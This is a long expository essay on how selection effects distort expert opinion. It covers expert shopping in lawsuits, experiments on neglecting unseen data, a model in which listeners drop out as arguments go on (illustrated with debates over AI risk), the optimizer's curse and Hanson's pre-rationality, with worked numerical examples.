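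Gelbach gives the example of a lawsuit over whether soil is contaminated. Each expert runs a test that wrongly finds contamination in 5% of clean samples and misses it in 25% of contaminated ones. If the soil is clean, a plaintiff who commissions 15 independent tests has a 54% chance of getting at least one that finds contamination, and with 100 tests the chance is over 99%. If the soil is contaminated, a defendant needs 16 tests to have a 99% chance of at least one clean result. The expert who testifies can truthfully report the result she got. In Gelbach's model, when enough money is at stake, both sides keep hiring until they find a helpful expert, and the experts who appear at trial then have "zero informational content".

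One can use these error rates to calculate how much weight a jury should give a plaintiff's expert who found contamination. That weight depends on how many experts the plaintiff was prepared to consult, even if the jury hears about only one.

| Most experts the plaintiff would consult | Chance of a helpful report if the soil is contaminated | Chance if it is clean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
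| 1 | 75% | 5% | 15 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23% | 4.4 |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 72% | 1.4 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 1.01 |

Richard Posner, a federal judge, suggested making lawyers name every expert they approached before choosing one to testify. If the plaintiff stopped at the first helpful report, the jury could infer that the earlier reports were unhelpful. Each unhelpful report has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. The combined ratio is 3.9 if the first helpful report comes from the second expert, 1.04 if it comes from the third, and 0.27 if it comes from the fourth. In the last case, the jury should take the plaintiff's favourable witness as evidence that the soil is clean.

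Gelbach doubts that disclosure would end expert mining. If a test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%, then one positive and one negative result together lower the probability that the soil is clean from 50% to 23%, because the negative result is more likely to be the wrong one. A plaintiff whose first expert was unhelpful might therefore still pay for a second. Gelbach doesn't think this would necessarily be bad, since the jury would have more information. He thinks the problem with the present rules is jurors' inability to take account of how many experts the parties consulted, rather than the number consulted.

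Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, objects that a competent lawyer seldom needs a second expert, because experts have reputations and publications, and lawyers talk to one another. Robertson cites a study of doctors who often testified about neurological birth injuries, in which only 21% worked about equally often for plaintiffs and defendants. A lawyer can pick someone whose existing views favour the client and get a helpful report at the first attempt. She could then truthfully disclose that she had consulted one expert, and the jury would think the top row of the table applied.

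This is closer to what happens when people choose a speciality because of what they already believe. Counting how many experts the lawyer consulted doesn't help, because the selection happened before she consulted anyone. The jury needs to know how the whole body of qualified experts would have answered. Robertson's remedy is to have an intermediary choose the expert, perhaps at random from a list of competent people, without telling the expert which side is asking. A party that disliked the answer could keep it to itself and hire an ordinary expert instead. But a party that wanted to present such a "blinded" expert would have to reveal every other blinded opinion it had obtained on the question.

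Two opposed advocates can bring out most of the relevant facts, but hearing them doesn't show how many other experts agree with each. Yudkowsky says most legal processes rest on the theory that someone always has a motive to bring up any given piece of evidence. He thinks that when there are only two possible answers, two clever and partisan arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. Robertson replies that a trial shows the jury one expert on each side whatever the balance of opinion in the field, which exaggerates the support for whichever side is in the minority.

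### What a persuasive case is worth

Specialists usually give reasons as well as opinions, and a good case may deserve some weight even if the person making it was always going to make it. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to persuade you that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things, but he can choose which ones to mention. If there is enough evidence to choose from and you take each piece at face value, he can make you believe whatever he likes.

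In the blog post *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replies that making a convincing argument is hard, and usually harder when the conclusion is false. If it's typically easy to argue convincingly for something false, dkl9 writes, "you're convinced by the wrong things". A convincing argument is therefore evidence for its conclusion, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

This seems right, but how weak the evidence is depends on how easily the field could build a persuasive case for a false claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field with many capable members could build a persuasive case for its central claim 90% of the time if the claim were true. In a subject where experiments quickly expose mistakes, it might manage this only 10% of the time if the claim were false, so a persuasive case would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 9. Where hardly anything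 can be tested, it might manage it 60% of the time, and the same case would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A case is also stronger evidence if it persuades people who know the subject well, because such a case is harder to build for a false claim than one that persuades a jury. The evidence here is the quality of the case, and the specialist's own conviction adds nothing to it.

If a strong case is evidence for a claim, a weak one is evidence against it. The speaker who names every head is in effect a clever arguer for the coin that favours heads. If he can name only three heads in ten flips, the coin probably favours tails. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* applies this to arguments in general. If a source passes on only its best material and that material is poor, what it held back was presumably worse. This could explain some cases in which people become more confident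 in a view after hearing an argument against it, which psychologists have tended to regard as irrational.

In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky says that your belief should start at 50% and rise with each point the clever arguer makes, since each one rules out the possibility that he had no more to say. When he stops, it should drop sharply, because you then know he has no further points. Another commenter adds that you should end where you began if his evidence is exactly as good as you would expect from an arguer of his ability when the facts are evenly balanced.

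Yudkowsky also warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore any argument one dislikes. People who object to a contrary argument have usually taken a side already and probably know its best points. They have no reason to suppose that the other side is hiding further facts that support their own view, so a new fact against that view should still count. Similarly, a filter on who enters a field can give an outsider reason to discount the number of specialists who believe a claim, but not the result of an experiment that anyone can repeat.

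### Whether people make the correction unaided

The case of homeopathy suggests that people can correct for selection when the filter is obvious and they already distrust the conclusion. Experiments suggest that in other cases people often don't correct for it, even when they know exactly how the filter works.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six values, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six values and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the 74 people in the main group all the remaining values on the side they had guessed, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. If you had guessed "above", any value you didn't see had to be below 100, and on average it would be 70. A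 control group of 38 people saw the same values plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one, so they had the same information without having to infer it. All participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could begin.

In one of the eight tasks, participants who had guessed "above" could see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting each of the two missing values as 70 lowers the estimate to 110, which was the median answer in the control group. The median in the main group was 120, halfway between the correct answer of 110 and the 130 that someone would give if they forgot the missing values.

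Across all eight tasks, Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0 (the correct inference) to 1 (averaging whatever is visible). The main group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. In the main group and two variants of it, 60% of participants were best described as either making the correct inference or ignoring the missing values altogether, so the average difference doesn't mean that most people made half of the correction.

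People who ignored the missing values mostly seem not to have thought of them, rather than being unable to do the sums. When Enke put a reminder on the screen to pay attention to the values they couldn't see, neglect fell by about half. Making the numbers harder to average increased neglect, even though working out what was missing was just as easy. Another group, who completed six practice tasks and learned the true answer after each, showed as much neglect as people who had no practice.

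Enke's participants faced a simple filter, with a full description of it and money at stake. An outsider judging a field of specialists usually has to guess at the filter, and has even less reason to think about the people who never entered. But the participants had no reason to suspect anyone's motives, and suspicion may have some of the same effect as the on-screen reminder.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes. In such a setting, people see the results of projects others invested in, but not how the rejected projects would have turned out. Suppose that half of all possible projects would succeed, and that experienced investors have a test that passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones (invented figures). Then 80% of the projects they back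 will succeed. A newcomer who takes this as the success rate of projects in general will invest in projects he should turn down.

The game confirmed two less obvious predictions of a model that Jehiel published in 2018. Neglect did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated, and less harm when investors' information was more closely correlated. The example above suggests why. If the experienced investors had no test and chose at random, half of their projects would fail and the newcomer would get an accurate picture, so their skill is what misleads him. If the newcomer has seen the same test results as they did, the projects they backed are a fair guide to any project that has passed. Outsiders may misjudge a capable profession in the same way, because if its members are good at choosing which cases to take on, their record will make their methods look better than they are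 for cases in general.

### When specialists guess what their peers think

Specialists know who is in their own group, so they might be expected to notice that it is selected. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides some evidence on whether they do. It reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, most of them specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting or digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). Participants estimated how likely it was that digital minds would exist by 2040 and predicted the median answer of the others in their expert group.

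| Group | Participants | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts underestimated their peers by 18 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, but their error was small enough to be due to chance.

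Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations but don't choose between them. The AI experts may have thought they had special insights that made them more confident than their peers, or that other people were generally too conservative. Social or professional pressure may discourage people from saying that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make the view look rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed enough for this. At least two participants did consider self-selection, with one expecting it to raise the digital minds researchers' estimates and another expecting the less sceptical social scientists to be overrepresented.

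Caviola and Saad's comparison of their results with a larger, more representative survey gives one reason to favour the explanation based on selection. That survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, covered 582 AI researchers, and its median respondent gave AI systems with subjective experience a 25% chance of existing by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 34% for 2040, close to the 32% that the AI experts predicted. The experts may have known fairly accurately what AI researchers in general think, and gone wrong by applying it to the unusual group who answered Caviola and Saad's survey.

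The comparison is rough. The larger survey didn't cover brain simulations. The smaller one did, but it only counted minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, and its AI group included people who work on policy. Selection towards early dates also can't explain why the seven forecasters erred in the opposite direction, although with so few people that may be chance. A future survey could test the explanation by asking participants for two predictions, one for the respondents and one for their profession as a whole. Participants who neglect selection would give the same figure for both.

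## When people drop out as the arguments go on

The filters described so far act once, when people enter a field or answer a survey. A filter can also act repeatedly while people learn the case for a claim, because those who find an early argument weak tend to lose interest and miss the later ones. Philip Trammell, an economist, describes this in a blog post that the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* His examples of claims that people might investigate this way are that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropists' money.

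In his model, each round of arguments has a true strength, but each listener perceives that strength plus a random error that averages zero. Listeners leave if they find the first round too weak. The others state their remaining objections, an advocate replies with a second round, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the case in depth believe the claim, because only people who happened to find the earlier arguments persuasive heard the later ones.

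Suppose 1,000 people start listening to four rounds of arguments (these numbers and those below are invented for illustration). Each person judges the strength of each round with an independent error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People stay only if the round seems stronger than 0. A round with a true strength of 0 then keeps 50% of its listeners, and a round with a true strength of 1 keeps 84%.

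| Round | People left after it, true strength 0 | People left after it, true strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 841 |
| 2 | 250 | 708 |
| 3 | 125 | 596 |
| 4 | 62 | 501 |

Everyone who remains at the end accepts the case whichever column is true, so the evidence of its strength is the share of listeners who stayed, not their agreement. A randomly chosen listener is eight times as likely to last all four rounds if the true strength is 1.

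Some sceptics in this example do hear the whole case. With a true strength of 0, 125 people hear the fourth round and half of them reject it, so an outsider who tracked down all 125 would see that the case was weak. But people don't usually discard everything they have heard because of one poor reply. Suppose instead that those who reach the fourth round judge all four rounds together, and believe the claim if their four impressions add up to more than 0. About 120 of the 125 (96%) then believe it even though the case has no strength, because three favourable impressions usually outweigh one bad one. If the true strength is 1, over 99% believe it.

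The share who stayed is also hard to interpret. If a sympathetic audience sees every round as 1 stronger than it is, a case with a true strength of 0 also keeps 501 people. The outsider therefore has to know something about the people who started, as with the thirty entrants in the previous section. Even a case known to be strong is limited evidence, because people can build strong cases for some false claims.

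### Why each sceptic seems to be wrong

Trammell's second point concerns long arguments in which each step seems plausible by itself. Suppose an argument has ten steps, 90% of the listeners who reach each step accept it, and people leave at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 listeners, 100 leave at the first step, 90 at the second and 39 at the tenth, and 349 accept the whole argument. A believer who asks a sceptic why they left will hear an objection that 90% of the people who considered that step thought mistaken. The believer will also know a reply that satisfies nearly everyone who has heard it, but the sceptic left before it came up.

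Believers in this position feel very secure, but 65% of the listeners found something they couldn't accept. The sceptics may well be right as a group, even if each is probably wrong about the step they reject. If a claim depends on ten independent steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the claim has only a 35% chance of being true.

This effect depends on the claim needing every step. If any one of several arguments would establish the claim, a listener who rejects one of them has no good reason to leave. The effect doesn't depend much on listeners taking the arguments in order. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Noosphere89's post, suggests that people may come across all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject, but he doubts that this changes much.

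Weak opening arguments can protect later ones from criticism. Noosphere89 quotes 1a3orn, who compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story puts off wary people early and leaves the swindler with those likely to pay. An abrasive leader may also drive away potential critics. In the four-round example with a true strength of 0, 62 people hear the last round and reject it. If the first round had a strength of −1 instead, only 20 would.

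### How much selection is enough to matter?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, raised a related worry in 2023 about the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. He thought no community had searched for arguments against the danger as hard as worried people had searched for arguments for it. He didn't attribute this to a conspiracy, and pointed out that we don't need one to explain the large number of medieval proofs of God's existence either.

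Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but that doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. He thought that when advocates on both sides have argued for decades, selection usually means that it takes a few more minutes to find the main arguments. He didn't think it obliged anyone to default to uncertainty.

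Bensinger is right that the existence of selection settles very little by itself. A filter on syllables leaves the evidence almost unchanged, while one that keeps 62 listeners out of 1,000 can manufacture a consensus. The disagreement is about how strong the filter is. Bensinger argued that even a tenfold difference in effort matters less as a debate matures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 20 good arguments to find and that a year's search finds half of those still undiscovered. If one side searches for ten years and the other for one, the first will have about 20 and the second 10. If they search for a hundred years and ten, both will have practically all of theirs.

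But Bensinger also conceded that the search for arguments against AI risk had been shallower, more like the effort people put into winning a conversation at work than a full-time job. If good counterarguments take full-time work to find, decades of shallow searching could miss them.

Bensinger also said that MIRI's founder set out to build advanced AI as quickly as possible and became alarmed only after examining the assumption that it would go well. He added that an early donor who liked the institute's optimism later withdrew his support. If so, the founder can't have started out as a pessimist. This is weaker evidence about people who joined MIRI later, when its pessimism was well known.

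Sempere said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but that he gave fuzzy arguments much less weight. Trammell's model supports him, because bad arguments survive in it through errors in people's impressions of them. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1, an argument with a true strength of −1 seems good to 16% of listeners, who can then form a community of believers. If the standard deviation is 0.25, as it might be for a proof that people can check line by line, the argument seems good to about 3 in 100,000.

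### Critics who answer badly

Believers often say that they have read the critics and found their arguments weak. Raemon, another commenter on Noosphere89's post, at first held back from accepting the arguments about AI risk because he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. He read the published replies over four years and changed his mind because many of the critics didn't seem to understand the main points, let alone address them.

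*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the four-round example, sceptics are slightly more likely to have missed part of the case when it is weak. With a true strength of 0, 93% of the people who leave do so before hearing the fourth round, compared with 81% with a true strength of 1, because people leave sooner when the case is weak. So we can't conclude from sceptics' limited exposure that they would change their minds if they read more.

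Raemon's evidence is better than a count of uninformed sceptics, since he was reading people who had bothered to reply. A false claim should be easier to refute than a true one, so if capable critics repeatedly fail to refute a claim, that is evidence for it. Noosphere89 agreed that this was some evidence, but thought selection kept anyone from learning much from arguments. The best potential critics may have left after the first round to work on something else, and Raemon was already partly convinced when he judged the replies. He has since found critics who, in his view, engaged with most of the real points. They haven't persuaded him that the danger is small, although some gave him other ways of looking at the problem that might affect what to do about it.

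### Judging the arguments directly

As Bensinger recommended, a reader can assess the arguments instead of counting believers and critics. In the four-round example, if a neutral reader hears every round and finds each one stronger than 0, the likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of a true strength of 1 over a true strength of 0. The agreement of all the survivors had a ratio of 1.

But the figure of 8 assumes that the reader's errors are independent between rounds. Someone who enjoys this style of reasoning, or who hopes the conclusion is true, may make the same error every time. If the error is identical in all four rounds, a reader who accepts the first round will accept the rest, and the ratio falls to 84/50, or about 1.7.

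Errors of this kind can be large. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people stated their beliefs on eight political topics, then rated the quality of arguments about them. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The effect may be especially strong for political questions. Even so, a reader who began with a strong leaning and found the whole case convincing should count that as closer to one favourable impression than to four.

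### Paying people to hear the whole case

Researchers can measure the dropout effect by choosing people at random and paying them to hear every round, whatever they come to think. In the four-round example, if everyone judges the four rounds together, 50% of such a group would believe a case with a true strength of 0, and 98% would believe one with a true strength of 1. Among people free to leave, the figures for those who reached the last round were 96% and over 99%, so close that they barely help to tell the two cases apart.

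The experimenter should also ask after each round who would have stopped listening. With a true strength of 0, only 43% of the people who would have left before the fourth round end up as believers, compared with 96% of the rest. A second group could hear an equally polished case for a claim the experimenter knows is false, to show how many people a skilful advocate can persuade regardless of the truth. The structured debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI, discussed later, kept both sides listening, but its participants weren't picked at random.

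In an earlier experiment, Scott Alexander (2016), in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, asked about 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk and the fifth was an unrelated placebo. Dropping out during the reading was a small problem, since 70% said they finished and another 22% read at least half. On a scale from 1 to 10, average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. (A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the follow-up.)

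The placebo group makes this reasonable evidence that an essay can change minds a little. It is much weaker evidence of how outsiders would react to the whole case, because the participants had chosen to read a blog that discussed the subject. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it fairly well. Participants who knew very little about AI thought the risk less important. Alexander suspected that people study the subject partly because they already think it matters, which is selection on prior belief.

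Vael Gates's *Interviews* came closer to a random audience. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them randomly selected from submissions to two machine-learning conferences, although researchers could decline. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. The 55 included 30 people who hadn't heard of AI alignment, the field that studies this problem. Those who had heard of it were only a bit more likely to call the argument valid.

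That is a fairly good result for a first round, and the small gap suggests that familiarity alone hadn't sorted these researchers very sharply. But if 58% of listeners stayed after each of four rounds, only 11% would be left. When Gates contacted participants again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but that figure doesn't show how many became more worried. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, so at most four could have dropped out of the follow-up because the subject bored them.

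A small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, tested readings on 28 randomly selected researchers who had published machine-learning papers. They tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that were popular among effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI. They preferred more technical pieces by people in their own field. One would expect this if a community's favourite arguments are the ones that persuaded the people who stayed. But the study measured how much the researchers liked and agreed with each reading, and how informative they found it, not whether it changed their minds. Commenters also pointed out that the highest-rated series barely mentioned the danger from AI, so its readers may have had little to disagree with.

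## Specialists who entered because of good early evidence

Some people believe a field's central claim before they enter it because they have seen good evidence for it. A medical student might read an impressive trial report years before most doctors have heard of the drug, and decide to specialise in the disease it treats. A classmate might choose the same specialty because he has trusted the drug since childhood, when his mother swore by it. An outsider who ignores both students loses what she learned from the trial, but if he believes both, he gives the mother's opinion as much weight as the trial. He usually can't tell the two students apart, but he can correct the specialists' average opinion if he has some idea how much of the variation in people's beliefs comes from evidence.

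### The reliability ratio

In log-odds, we can write each person's belief at entry as a sum:

belief at entry = common starting point + early evidence + prior leaning

The common starting point is the average opinion in the population. *Early evidence* is the relevant evidence a person saw before entry, measured as its log likelihood ratio. *Prior leaning* is the rest of the person's difference from the average, such as the effect of temperament or upbringing. Both average zero across the population, so some people have seen evidence against the claim and some lean against it.

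The *reliability ratio* is the share of the variation in entry beliefs that comes from early evidence:

reliability ratio = variance of early evidence ÷ (variance of early evidence + variance of prior leaning)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If evidence and leaning are independent and each follows a bell curve, then:

entrants' average early evidence = reliability ratio × entrants' total shift

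To see why, take everyone whose belief is exactly 2 above the starting point. They got there through different mixes of evidence and leaning, but their average early evidence is 2 times the slope of the line that best predicts evidence from belief. That slope is the covariance of evidence and belief divided by the variance of belief. Because leaning is unrelated to evidence, the covariance equals the variance of the evidence, so the slope is the reliability ratio. The same slope applies at every level of belief, so averaging over the entrants gives the formula wherever the threshold lies.

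In the invented population used earlier, the starting point is −3 and the standard deviation of belief is 1.5. The 5% with the strongest belief enter, so the entrants' average is 3.09 above the starting point. If the reliability ratio is 0.25, early evidence accounts for 0.77 of that 3.09. An outsider who starts at −3 and accepts only this part ends up at −2.23, a probability of about 9.7%. He would stay at 4.7% if he ignored the specialists and go to 52% if he adopted their average belief.

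| Reliability ratio | Part of the shift kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 2.32 | 34% |
| 1 | 3.09 | 52% |

With a ratio of 0.25, the specialists' belief has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 instead of the 22 that their average seems to imply. A moderate amount of leaning is enough to cause this reduction. The standard deviations are 0.75 for early evidence and 1.3 for leaning, so leaning accounts for three-quarters of the shift even though it varies less than twice as much as evidence does.

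The same correction works when belief only partly determines who enters, as long as entry depends on a person's total belief and not separately on its parts. If belief has a correlation of 0.3 with the entry score, the shift is 0.93. A quarter of this is 0.23, which gives a corrected estimate of 5.9%.

The reliability ratio can't be calculated from a survey of the field alone. One way to estimate it is to find people outside the field who have all seen the same evidence and measure how much they still disagree. If their beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 1.5 in the whole population, leaning accounts for 1.69 of the total variance of 2.25, and the reliability ratio is about 0.25.

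The formula can fail when good evidence is rare and decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of people have seen an experiment that raises their log-odds by 4, nobody else has any evidence, and leaning has a standard deviation of 1.3. If about 5% of the population enters the field, people who saw the experiment make up roughly 36% of the entrants. The entrants' average early evidence is about 1.4, more than twice the 0.5 that the formula gives. But specialists with evidence this strong can usually say what it is, and the outsider can look at the experiment.

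People's evidence may also depend on their leaning, since those who like an idea tend to look for support for it. Entrants then hold more favourable evidence than the formula implies, but each piece deserves less trust because they searched selectively.

### Shared evidence and private luck

Adding 0.77 to the outsider's log-odds makes sense if the entrants share much the same evidence, such as a trial report they have all read. The outsider should count the trial once, however many specialists cite it. Adding 0.77 is too much if each entrant had a separate private signal, such as the progress of a few patients she treated herself. Some practitioners will see several patients recover by chance, and they are the most likely to enter.

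In the running example, suppose that everyone in the population has a private signal, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 in log-odds. Signals tend to point towards the truth, so they average +0.28 if the claim is true and −0.28 if it is false (half the variance in each case). With the same threshold as before, 7.3% of people enter if the claim is true and 3.3% if it is false. The entrants' signals average 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false, so a typical entrant will report encouraging early experiences either way.

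Now suppose the outsider meets one entrant and learns that her private signal had a weight of 0.77, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. People with that signal are 2.2 times as common in the population if the claim is true as if it is false. Entrants are also 2.2 times as common, so people with that signal make up the same share of entrants in both cases. Meeting her is therefore no evidence, and the further discount takes the outsider from 9.7% back to 4.7%. As with the thirty entrants earlier, the remaining evidence is the number of people who entered, which the outsider can use only if he knows how many to expect.

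Most fields lie between these cases. Homeopaths who rely on their own patients' recoveries are close to the private case. A field whose members all cite the same three trials is close to the shared case, although those trials may be the luckiest of many. A field can form around a fluke because a fluke is more likely than a dull result to attract people.

### Choosing what one overrates

Reasonable people can end up in fields they overrate without wishful thinking. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) models rational people with differing priors who each choose the action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, so they tend to be too optimistic about the action they choose.

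Choosing a speciality works the same way. To use invented numbers, suppose a student is deciding between three fields, and each field's central idea has a 50% chance of being right, a log-odds of 0. Her estimate of each field's log-odds has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and she picks the field with the highest estimate. The largest of three errors averages 0.85, so she will typically give her chosen field's idea about a 70% chance of being right. With ten fields, the largest error averages 1.54, and she will typically give it about 82%. Other students make different errors and pick different fields, so each field fills up with people who overrate it, even though they all did the best they could with their own estimates.

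Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choice, blame their failures on outside causes, and overestimate how precise their estimates are. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, a related paper, shows that misplaced precision also arises because even people who update as well as they can give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate and too little to information whose precision they underestimate. As a result, they think their final estimate is more precise than it is, and this error tends to grow as they get more data. Long experience in a field may therefore make a specialist more overconfident.

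Decision analysts call a closely related effect the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler, in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), gave this name to the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains that the decision needn't be bad. The student who picks the most promising field is still choosing sensibly, but she would be wrong to expect the field to do as well as she estimated. Gelman agrees with a commenter that the winner's curse in auctions is mathematically similar. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

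Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism". When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjustment has the same form as the reliability formula:

adjusted estimate = average of all options + ratio × (raw estimate − average of all options)

The ratio here is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between the options. Suppose the three fields' true log-odds also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Real differences and errors then contribute equally to the variation, so the ratio is 0.5. The best-looking field has an average raw estimate of 1.20, or 77%. Halving it gives 0.60, or 65%. This equals the average true log-odds of the best-looking field, so a student who makes this adjustment can expect not to be disappointed on average.

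The adjustment is enough for her because each field has its own true value. An outsider who hears from one of a thousand people with private signals about the same claim needs more than this adjustment, because the people he never meets also had evidence about that claim.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, because that option then usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures and confirmed that expected disappointment falls as the true values get further apart.

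Experiments suggest that people don't make the adjustment unprompted. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. The effect was larger when there were more options, when their true values were closer together, and when those values were more uncertain. A student choosing between young fields with few results faces the same conditions. The overoptimism appeared even without any wish to justify a choice afterwards, so a specialist's sincerity is little evidence that her estimate is sound.

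### Should a specialist give up her own leaning?

So far, an outsider has made the correction. A specialist who discovers that much of her confidence comes from an optimistic temperament might also wonder whether she should correct for it herself. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) gives an argument that she should.

Hanson considers two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite, and who attribute the disagreement to their different priors. He imagines that each astronomer has a *pre-prior*, a set of beliefs from before learning which prior he would receive. He proposes a condition called *pre-rationality*, which says that a person's pre-prior, once updated on which priors everyone received, should give the same probabilities as that person's actual prior.

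Suppose one astronomer's prior gives an infinite universe a 70% chance and his colleague's gives it 30% (the numbers are invented). The first astronomer's pre-prior must then give an infinite universe a 70% chance if he received the 70% prior, and a 30% chance if the two priors were swapped. Since these figures differ, he can't believe that the chance of an infinite universe is the same however the priors were assigned. To keep his prior, he has to believe that the process that gave it to him was correlated with the size of the universe, and that his colleague's prior was correlated with that size only to the extent that it varied with his own.

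This is very hard to believe if the priors came from genes. Hanson points out that a child is no more likely to inherit a gene for optimism when optimism is more appropriate, and that a sister's genes track the truth as well as one's own. He thinks much the same is true of attitudes children copy from the adults around them. A person who accepts that her temperament came about this way has no reason to trust it over other people's.

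In the running example, Hanson's argument implies that the specialist should subtract her prior leaning and keep her early evidence. If she is at 52% and leaning accounts for three-quarters of her distance from the starting point, she would move to about 9.7%. She should keep the leaning only if she has reason to think that the process that produced it responded to the facts, in which case some of it was really evidence.

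The philosopher and programmer Wei Dai objects with the example of a robot whose programmer flips a coin to decide whether the robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot knows this, yet it can keep its odd belief without breaking any law of probability. Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain how someone who isn't pre-rational should become so. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, abramdemski (2018) shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position, but has no idea how the correction should work in general. Hanson replies that a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point is too hard to find all at once, and that he was only proposing one more constraint.

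Dai's objection shows that the laws of probability alone don't force anyone to give up a leaning, but it doesn't give the robot any reason to keep one. According to abramdemski, Yudkowsky takes a less demanding view than Hanson, on which people needn't abandon a prior merely because they find that a biased process produced it, since every chain of justification contains some bias.

A commenter on abramdemski's post asked why anyone should expect the average person's prior to be better than their own. In their example, everyone sets a prior for each proposition by rolling a die and dividing the result by ten, so priors range from 10% to 60% and average 35%. The commenter saw no point in replacing one arbitrary number with another.

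But the average does better here. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the proposition is false, stating the average of 35% scores 0.123, while stating the result of the die scores 0.152 on average. If it is true, the scores are 0.423 and 0.452. The average scores 0.029 lower either way because it removes the noise from the die. The average can still be a bad estimate, and so can the population's starting point of 4.7%, because correcting for leaning removes an error that differs between people but not one that everybody shares.

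### Whether correct forecasts restore a specialist's weight

A specialist who made correct predictions early on sometimes deserves more trust. It depends on whether a specialist who already leaned toward the field's claims would have made the same predictions.

Suppose 25% of the specialists in a field are informed, and give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The other 75% lean towards the field's claims and say "yes" 95% of the time regardless of the facts. (These numbers are invented.) The outsider asks a specialist one question, waits until the correct answer is known, and then works out how likely she is to be informed. The last column of the table shows how much evidence her next "yes" would give him.

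| What happened | Chance that she is informed | Likelihood ratio of her next "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast yet | 25% | 1.2 |
| She said "yes" and was right | 22% | 1.17 |
| She said "no" and was right | 84% | 2.6 |
| She said "yes" and was wrong | 6.6% | 1.04 |
| She said "no" and was wrong | 57% | 1.7 |

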